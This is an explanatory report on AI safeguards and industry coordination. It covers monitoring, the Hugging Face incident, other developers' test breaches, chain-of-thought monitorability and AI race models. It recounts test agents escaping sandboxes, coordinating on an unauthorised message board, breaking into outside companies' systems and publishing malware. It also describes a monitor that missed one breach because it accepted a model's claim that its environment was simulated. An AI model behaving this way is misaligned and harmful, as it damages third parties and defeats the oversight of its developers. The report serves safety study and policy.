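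Monitoring can catch an agent that escapes. A second program reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Some monitors work live and can block an action before it happens. Others review records afterwards, which is cheaper but may be too late to prevent harm. The company pays for the computing and for staff to answer alerts. Outside testers have found gaps in a company's monitoring of its own agents.

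### Weight security and approval limits

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and train away its refusals. Securing the weights therefore protects both the developer's investment and its other safeguards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security work that the company began in April 2026. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped work on most new features. These measures did not require rivals to take part, although one company says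 it cannot reach the highest levels of security alone.

Thieves can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic reported that its countermeasures cut the data such copiers collected by 90 to 99 percent.

Deployers can also require human approval for only the most important actions. A travel agency might let an AI agent compare flights and draft an itinerary but require an employee to approve each payment. If the agent chooses the wrong flight, the employee can catch the mistake before the agency loses money. Approvals take staff time, and the delay grows with the number of actions that need them.

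Some products automate part of the work of reviewing an AI agent's actions. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks dangerous actions that the agent tries to take on its own. This saves people from approving hundreds of trivial steps, but they depend on the classifier to recognise the dangerous ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals of hacking requests and turned off the filters it uses in its public products, according to OpenAI (2026). It relied on a sandbox that had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the test.

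Agents found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to get onto the internet, where they looked for ways to pass the test. Some of them concluded that Hugging Face might have the solutions and broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

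The test encouraged persistence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a similar message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity took down the package server, and OpenAI repaired it and tightened its controls. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

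OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on this test. It later tried its current monitoring system on the records and estimated that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they had not done in June.

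The safeguards in OpenAI's public products might have helped too. In a test the company built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI could have installed this protection itself, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the agents' behaviour without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or its plans to fix them, so the figures for what monitoring would have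 caught come only from OpenAI. The investigators also arrived after the harm, whereas an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's) might already have been there. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI then required chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use software tools. It required the same for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also began building more isolated sandboxes and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was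 still on hold, and OpenAI said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases where Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August, the company found a fourth case from January.

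These models already had internet access because of a configuration error in the tests, which an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It changed its view after a longer study found that its models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on the real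 internet could be different.

Anthropic also ran its safeguards on the records of the three incidents from the first review. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The hacking filters from its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reviewed chains of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. Three cases are too few to rank the safeguards, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a monitor that accepts a model's claims without checking them.

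Meta disclosed a similar breach in August. It said that a configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. One supplier's mistake had affected two competing developers, each of which could have checked the connection itself.

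Google had known about three cases of its own since July but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Google said its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems. Such silence hurts other developers, since Anthropic looked for its own incidents only because OpenAI had published one. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

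### Why companies install too little

A company can have too little reason to install a safeguard on its own when much of the benefit goes to outsiders. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring costs a developer $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 10 percent to 2 percent. A breach would cost the developer $10 million and outsiders $40 million. Monitoring saves the developer an average of 0.08 × $10 million, or $0.8 million a year, which is less than it costs, so a developer that considers only its own losses will skip it, whatever its rivals do. When outsiders' losses are included, monitoring saves an average of 0.08 × $50 million, or $4 million a year, which is twice what it costs.

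Liability for outsiders' losses would change its decision, even if no other developer were liable.

This doesn't fully explain the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was also a victim. According to Axios, its agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including login details for its security monitoring. OpenAI had its own reasons to watch the test more closely, and it already had the monitors. It seems to have misjudged what its models could do and so underestimated the risk.

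Some of the missing precautions were also simple and required no major change to the model. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to confirm before each test that the sandbox has no internet access. Testers should also make sure that the task has a solution, and tell the model what it may and may not do. They should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

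Developers also have a legitimate reason to switch some safeguards off. A model that refuses every hacking task will look harmless in a hacking test, even if a jailbreak would show it is very capable. Developers therefore have to remove refusals and filters for the test, which makes the remaining protections more important. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed refusals and filters without strengthening the remaining protections enough.

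A safeguard can stop working if people neglect it after installing it. Anthropic uses automated checks to find flaws in its training tasks, since a task that rewards cheating may teach a model to cheat elsewhere. During a month-long freeze in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of these training environments. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

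### Safeguards around someone else's model

Most deployers use a model that another company trained and runs. They can restrict the model's access to files, require approval for payments and keep records of what it does. They usually can't inspect its training data, read its weights or correct unwanted behavior that it learned in training.

The developer may not know about the habit either. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in its incidents, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A deployer, with far less access, can test the model on its own tasks but will probably miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

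The model a deployer builds its safeguards around can also change. A new version may be better overall but worse in a way that matters to a particular business. The blogger thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some of the newer model's scores for handling harmful requests had fallen, although most remained very high. A deployer can repeat its tests before switching versions, but it has no say in how the developer trains the next one.

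The safest limits hold however the model behaves. An agent without the password to a payment system cannot make a payment through it. If the only limit is a written instruction to ask before paying, the deployer is relying on the model to follow it. Withholding the password gives more protection than an instruction, but it also makes the agent less useful. The sandbox tests give some reason to check that the agent cannot reach any other password.

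Users can do less than companies can. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice can keep private details out of the conversation and check the answer with a doctor. They can't tell whether the company monitors its agents or protects its model weights, and they may not know which model produced the answer.

A developer's safeguards can also hinder people who need help. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, other companies' models refused its questions about hacking because their safeguards did not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face had to use open models, which it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models.

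## Which AI safeguards lose force when others lack them?

When one model refuses, an attacker can turn to another, as Hugging Face's investigators did. A provider that refuses a dangerous request keeps its own model out of the crime, but if the person then gets equally good help elsewhere, the victim is no safer. This substitution weakens safeguards that work by turning people away. Labels, identifiers and incident reports also depend on others, but because they are useful only if other people can read them.

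### Banned accounts

In an example with invented figures, five companies each offer an AI model good enough for a fraudster's purposes, and each has an 80 percent chance of spotting and banning the fraudster in time. A fraudster who gives up after one ban succeeds 20 percent of the time, but one who moves to another company after each ban succeeds about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), if the companies' chances are independent. If the first company to ban the fraudster warns the other four, and the warning raises each one's chance of a timely ban to 95 percent, the persistent fraudster's chance of success falls to about 35 percent.

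A ban can be useful even when it hardly slows an operation down. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America, which had set up a sham research centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. Losing the accounts therefore probably did little to hinder the campaign. But the reports gave OpenAI information about the operation's internal workings, including signs that the centre's local employees didn't know whom they were working for.

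OpenAI also banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists. It traced almost 100 articles to about a dozen outlets and passed information on both operations to the authorities, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. An editor who knows the false names can reject any further articles submitted under them, whichever model wrote the text.

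Warnings can also come from companies that don't sell AI models, such as messaging services, which see a different part of a fraud than AI companies do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) describes a lead from WhatsApp that prompted OpenAI to investigate a scam operation in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent personas, and may have contacted hundreds of targets.

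Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. A customer wrongly banned by one company can open an account with another, but not if all the companies act on the same false warning. It is therefore better for companies to share the evidence behind a ban than to copy each other's ban lists.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The main channel for warnings between leading developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out:

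| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Threats to models | Who may try to break in, and signs of an attack |
| Worrying capabilities | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting without human control |

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring or test their own models.

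In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* noted that it was unclear how members used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 partly clarified this, reporting that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the exchange to develop test questions about biology and hacking. The Forum also reported that members' models had become safer as a result, but it did not say how many warnings were shared or whether they had stopped any attacks. It is therefore hard to tell whether the channel's effect is closer to the 95 percent in the example above or to the original 80.

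The clearest case of cooperation is against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share signs of unauthorised distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from US models. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the companies spread their activity across several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Each provider could improve its own detection, but none could see a whole campaign alone, so the agencies also urged providers to pool what they saw.

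This cooperation helps the companies commercially, since a cheap copy can take their customers. It is therefore weak evidence that they would share embarrassing information, such as the break-ins that Google at first kept quiet. The Forum acknowledges that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Its director also asked the US government to clarify what antitrust law allows rivals to tell each other (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

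The Forum's membership is another limit. The agencies listed xAI's Grok among the targets, but xAI is not one of the six members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases its model's weights can't later ban a user, add a filter or recall the copies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that many of the leading Chinese models have open weights. Meserole points out that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier then releases the new model's weights, anyone can use those abilities, including people the original developer would have refused.

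The safeguards on a closed model still delay misuse. If open models are six months behind the best closed ones, good filters keep a new hacking ability away from most criminals for about six months. Software companies can use those months to find and fix the flaws that the ability would expose. Running a large open model also takes expensive hardware and some skill, which deters people acting on impulse. Well-funded groups, which can do the most damage, will be able to get both, so the filters protect against them least.

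### DNA synthesis screening

Some companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. An AI model's advice about a dangerous virus is more useful to an attacker who can also buy the DNA, so screening these orders guards against AI misuse without changing any AI model. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins, and ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

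A company that screens orders when its competitors don't still avoids supplying an attacker itself, and it creates a delay and a record that investigators can use. But the attacker can take the order to a competitor. Screening also takes staff time, because many flagged orders come from honest researchers, and a customer in a hurry may prefer a company that asks fewer questions. Screening is therefore more effective, and puts a company at less of a disadvantage, when its competitors also screen.

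The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded by a group of manufacturers in 2009, has common screening rules. It has estimated that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That share is impressive coverage of ordinary trade but a much weaker indication of protection from a determined attacker, who needs only one willing supplier outside the consortium.

It would also help if manufacturers shared warnings about refused orders. One refusal may be due to a clerical error, but three refusals to the same buyer in a month warrant a call to the police. Manufacturers have reasons to be careful about sharing, because customers' sequences are often trade secrets and a false alarm could damage an honest laboratory. The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers free screening software, which lowers the cost of screening.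 If screening is cheap enough, a small manufacturer may do it without waiting for its competitors.

### Marks on AI-made media

A provenance mark records where an image, video or recording came from. Developers mostly use two methods. Content Credentials attach a signed record of the tools that made or edited a file. The standard comes from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find.

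A developer can mark everything its models produce, but the mark does nothing for viewers until a website or an app reads it and shows them the result. Marking has grown much faster than reading. Google announced in November 2025 that it had put SynthID on more than 20 billion items. A month earlier, journalists at *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. The test used only one video, but the developer had marked it, so the failure occurred at the other seven platforms.

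The absence of a mark can also mislead people. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, participants would consider sharing about 30 percent of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, the figure was 16 percent for those and 36 percent for the false headlines without one. The warnings came from fact-checkers and had nothing to do with AI, but if some AI developers mark their images and others don't, viewers may similarly come to trust any image without a label.

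### Identifiers for AI agents

AI agents now visit websites, fill in forms and make purchases. A website operator who receives a strange order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and whom to contact. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers that would let others look up the system behind an agent and its history of incidents. A name alone is easy to fake, so some agents add a cryptographic signature to their requests. The website can check the signature only if it and the agent use a common format.

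An identifier becomes more useful as more honest agents carry one. Suppose that 1,000 agents visit a website and that 10 of them are harmful and carry no identifier. If a tenth of the 990 harmless agents identify themselves, 901 agents remain unidentified. Only about 1 percent of those are harmful, so the website can't reasonably turn them all away. If 99 percent of the harmless agents identify themselves, only about 20 agents remain unidentified, and half of them are harmful. An escaped agent would then stand out even if it never identified itself, and the website could block or question every unidentified visitor while affecting only about 10 harmless agents.

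Shared formats for agents are attracting support. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for agents, had 305 member organisations in October 2026, less than a year after its launch. Its members include banks, software companies and research institutions, but the membership count doesn't measure how many agents carry an identifier or how many websites check one.

### Incident reports that others can use

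A company learns something from studying its own accidents but more from other companies' accidents, especially when they share a cause, as Anthropic's and Meta's did. A prompt report from either could have led the other to check its connection.

Near misses are a good reason to pool reports. If ten companies each see an agent test the limits of its sandbox once a year, each may dismiss the incident as a curiosity, but someone who reads all ten reports may see a pattern. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a plan for confidential reporting. More than 120 technology organisations published the plan in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects, said at the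 time that no widely adopted system of this kind existed.

Public collections of AI incidents exist, but their entries are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, from car crashes to biased hiring. The OECD's incident monitor includes an entry titled *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026), which is about companies cooperating to stop copying. We would learn little about whether AI is becoming safer by counting that entry alongside a fatal crash.

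The Forum therefore wants precise definitions of a reportable incident. If the definition is vague, each company interprets it differently, and a careful company that reports everything looks more dangerous than a careless one that reports nothing. The Forum would reserve formal reports to government for serious events and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It also warns that companies will share less if a voluntary disclosure automatically triggers a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in keeping any such duty narrow, since they would have to meet it, but the concern is reasonable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices, so a country could have both.

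### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding dangerous information is a very demanding coordinated protection, because a single publisher can undo everyone else's restraint, and nobody can take the information back.

Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues to withhold results on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and that April scientists in Germany alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear explosives. American physicists later stopped publishing such results. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from their journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin.

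A leak doesn't require malice or carelessness, and Joliot-Curie showed neither. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning actors, each of whom can take a step alone. Each judges as best it can whether the step would do more good than harm. Because their judgments vary, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

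Suppose several laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each laboratory judges independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe.

| Laboratories | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If five laboratories agreed to follow a majority vote, three of them would have to make the same mistake for publication to go ahead, and the chance of that would fall below 1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that an actor in such a group talk to the others first, or give weight to the fact that they have held back, rather than act on its own judgment alone.

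A rule that lets any member block publication has the opposite problem. If each of the five members has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a finding that should be published, the group suppresses it 41 percent of the time. Laboratories that share training and assumptions may make the same mistakes, in which case a vote helps less than these figures suggest.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

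On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

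Both companies had told the US government about their findings and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to withhold them.

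Even partial silence was hard to keep. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, gives a timeline of the days before the official announcements. On November 25, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major cryptographic discoveries, and rumours spread. Four days later, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had seen a briefing on a forthcoming Anthropic paper, posted its title with the letters scrambled, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. The paper, which Anthropic published that evening, covered a different, largely theoretical result, so the episode did not reveal the secret weaknesses, but it showed how quickly one person's hint can lead others to look.

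The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports her view, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

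The US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both companies appear to be continuing. A pause by two companies would have the same weakness as their silence, because a third laboratory could make the same discovery and would not have to tell anyone.

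Goldwasser's argument is stronger against permanent secrecy than against a delay. Suppose four other groups each have a 2 percent chance per month of finding the same weakness. The chance that none finds it is about 62 percent over six months and about 38 percent (0.98⁴⁸) over a year. Silence is therefore most useful when people use the time to replace the weak systems quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace theirs several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and the US government has urged others to hurry too.

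### Keeping models' reasoning readable

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors that could read its chain of thought. Any developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable gets this benefit, whatever its competitors do. Developers need a common understanding because of what they give up to keep reasoning readable.

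Developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning in two ways. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. They might also adopt a design that reasons in internal numbers, which people can't read. Korbak and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that readable reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design choices affect it. The paper's endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and senior researchers from competing companies.

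The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, proposes four norms for the industry. Developers should create standard tests of how readable a model's reasoning is and publish the results. They should avoid training the reasoning to look nice. They should prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, at least until researchers have equally good ways to look inside a model. And they should count readability as a safety feature when choosing between designs, even if that means giving up a small gain in ability.

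These norms leave a lot of room for exceptions. The Forum attaches "all else equal" to two of them and accepts that other considerations may override its advice. For example, rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning might make the model safer even if the reasoning became less reliable as evidence. A developer could also invoke such an exception mainly to save money, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

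Money is likely to affect whether developers keep AI reasoning readable. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a coordination problem, because unreadable reasoning might deliver similar performance at a lower cost. They use "monitorability tax" for what a developer pays overall to keep reasoning readable, compared with the benefit to society.

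Suppose that readable reasoning saves each of two developers $30 million a year by catching faults, and that an unreadable design would save each $20 million in computing. If nothing else changed, both would keep the readable design. But suppose a developer that switches alone can also cut its prices and take customers worth $25 million from the other. It then gains 20 + 25 − 30, or $15 million. If its rival has already switched, keeping the readable design costs it $25 million, while switching costs it only $10 million. Both therefore switch, and each ends up $10 million worse off than if neither had. If the computing savings were much smaller and fewer customers were at stake, each would keep its reasoning readable without any agreement.

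Nobody yet knows how large the tax will be, and Delaney and colleagues argue that its size should determine whether voluntary agreements are enough. Whatever its size, developers would need a way to check one another. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outside researchers access to models' reasoning and publish four indicators of the reasoning's quality and of how well monitoring works. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

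The Forum does not recommend publishing the reasoning itself, because developers worried about embarrassment might train models to tidy it up. Giving outside researchers confidential access would avoid most of that pressure. Delaney and colleagues also want researchers to develop ways to monitor models that don't reason in words, in case developers switch to them anyway.

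## Why is it hard for one AI company to slow down alone?

Suppose two AI developers will have equally good models ready, one in March and the other in April, and three months of extra testing would uncover most of the dangerous faults in each. If both companies test, they release in June and July, and the first keeps its one-month lead. If only the first company tests, its rival releases in April and has the market to itself until June. The tests take the same staff time in both cases, but the first company loses more business if its rival doesn't test.

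An AI company that slows down alone may have more to lose than a haulier that caps its drivers' hours, because the first company to build a very capable system could gain a permanent advantage over its rivals.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

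The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, going from the lowest possible skill to the highest helps a team as much as dropping every precaution. If μ is close to 0, a team gets ahead mainly by dropping precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

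The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues compare them to researchers who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. In equilibrium all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

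se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

Suppose one of the two teams takes every precaution while the other stays at a safety level of 0.5. The careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 44 percent. Its average payoff halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. If both teams took every precaution, each would get 0.5 and there would be no disaster. But neither would want to keep that agreement, because a team certain of its rival's complete safety would do best by lowering its own to about 0.82, which would raise its payoff to 0.54. Trust alone would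 therefore not stop the race, which makes it closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance problem.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
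| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability cuts more corners if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level below the leader's by at least the gap in capability, and it is less willing to do this when the gap is large. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, which measures how much teams mind a rival winning, up to a maximum safety level of 1. A team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

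Halving enmity reduces the danger in every row of the table, and adding teams increases it. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than recklessness and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

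These results don't justify secrecy about safety. Armstrong and colleagues varied only what teams know about capability, and in equilibrium each team correctly anticipates how careful the others will be. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to reach an agreement. They mainly suggest reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and encouraging teams to merge.

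### How well does the model fit AI companies?

In the model, the race has one finish line and one prize. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) doubt that AI development has a definite end. Companies may instead race perpetually to stay ahead, and they would still have reason to hurry, especially if the gaps between them were small. The prize for coming first is also uncertain, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers, and in some industries these advantages outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

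Precautions don't always slow a company down. The Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause some of its training, so a better sandbox might have saved time overall. The race model leaves out setbacks like this because the only accident it includes is a final disaster. It also covers only the winner's AI, although in practice several developers' AIs are in use at once.

Drug companies also race to bring products to market, but they don't abandon safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

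Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies likelier to cooperate on safety. With invented payoffs, each factor corresponds to a number in one company's decision:

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Chance that the rival takes care | p |
| Shared upside | Payoff if both take care | 10 |
| Low exposure | Payoff for taking care alone | −4 |
| Low advantage | Payoff for cutting corners while the rival takes care | 8 |
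| Shared downside | Payoff if both cut corners | 2 |

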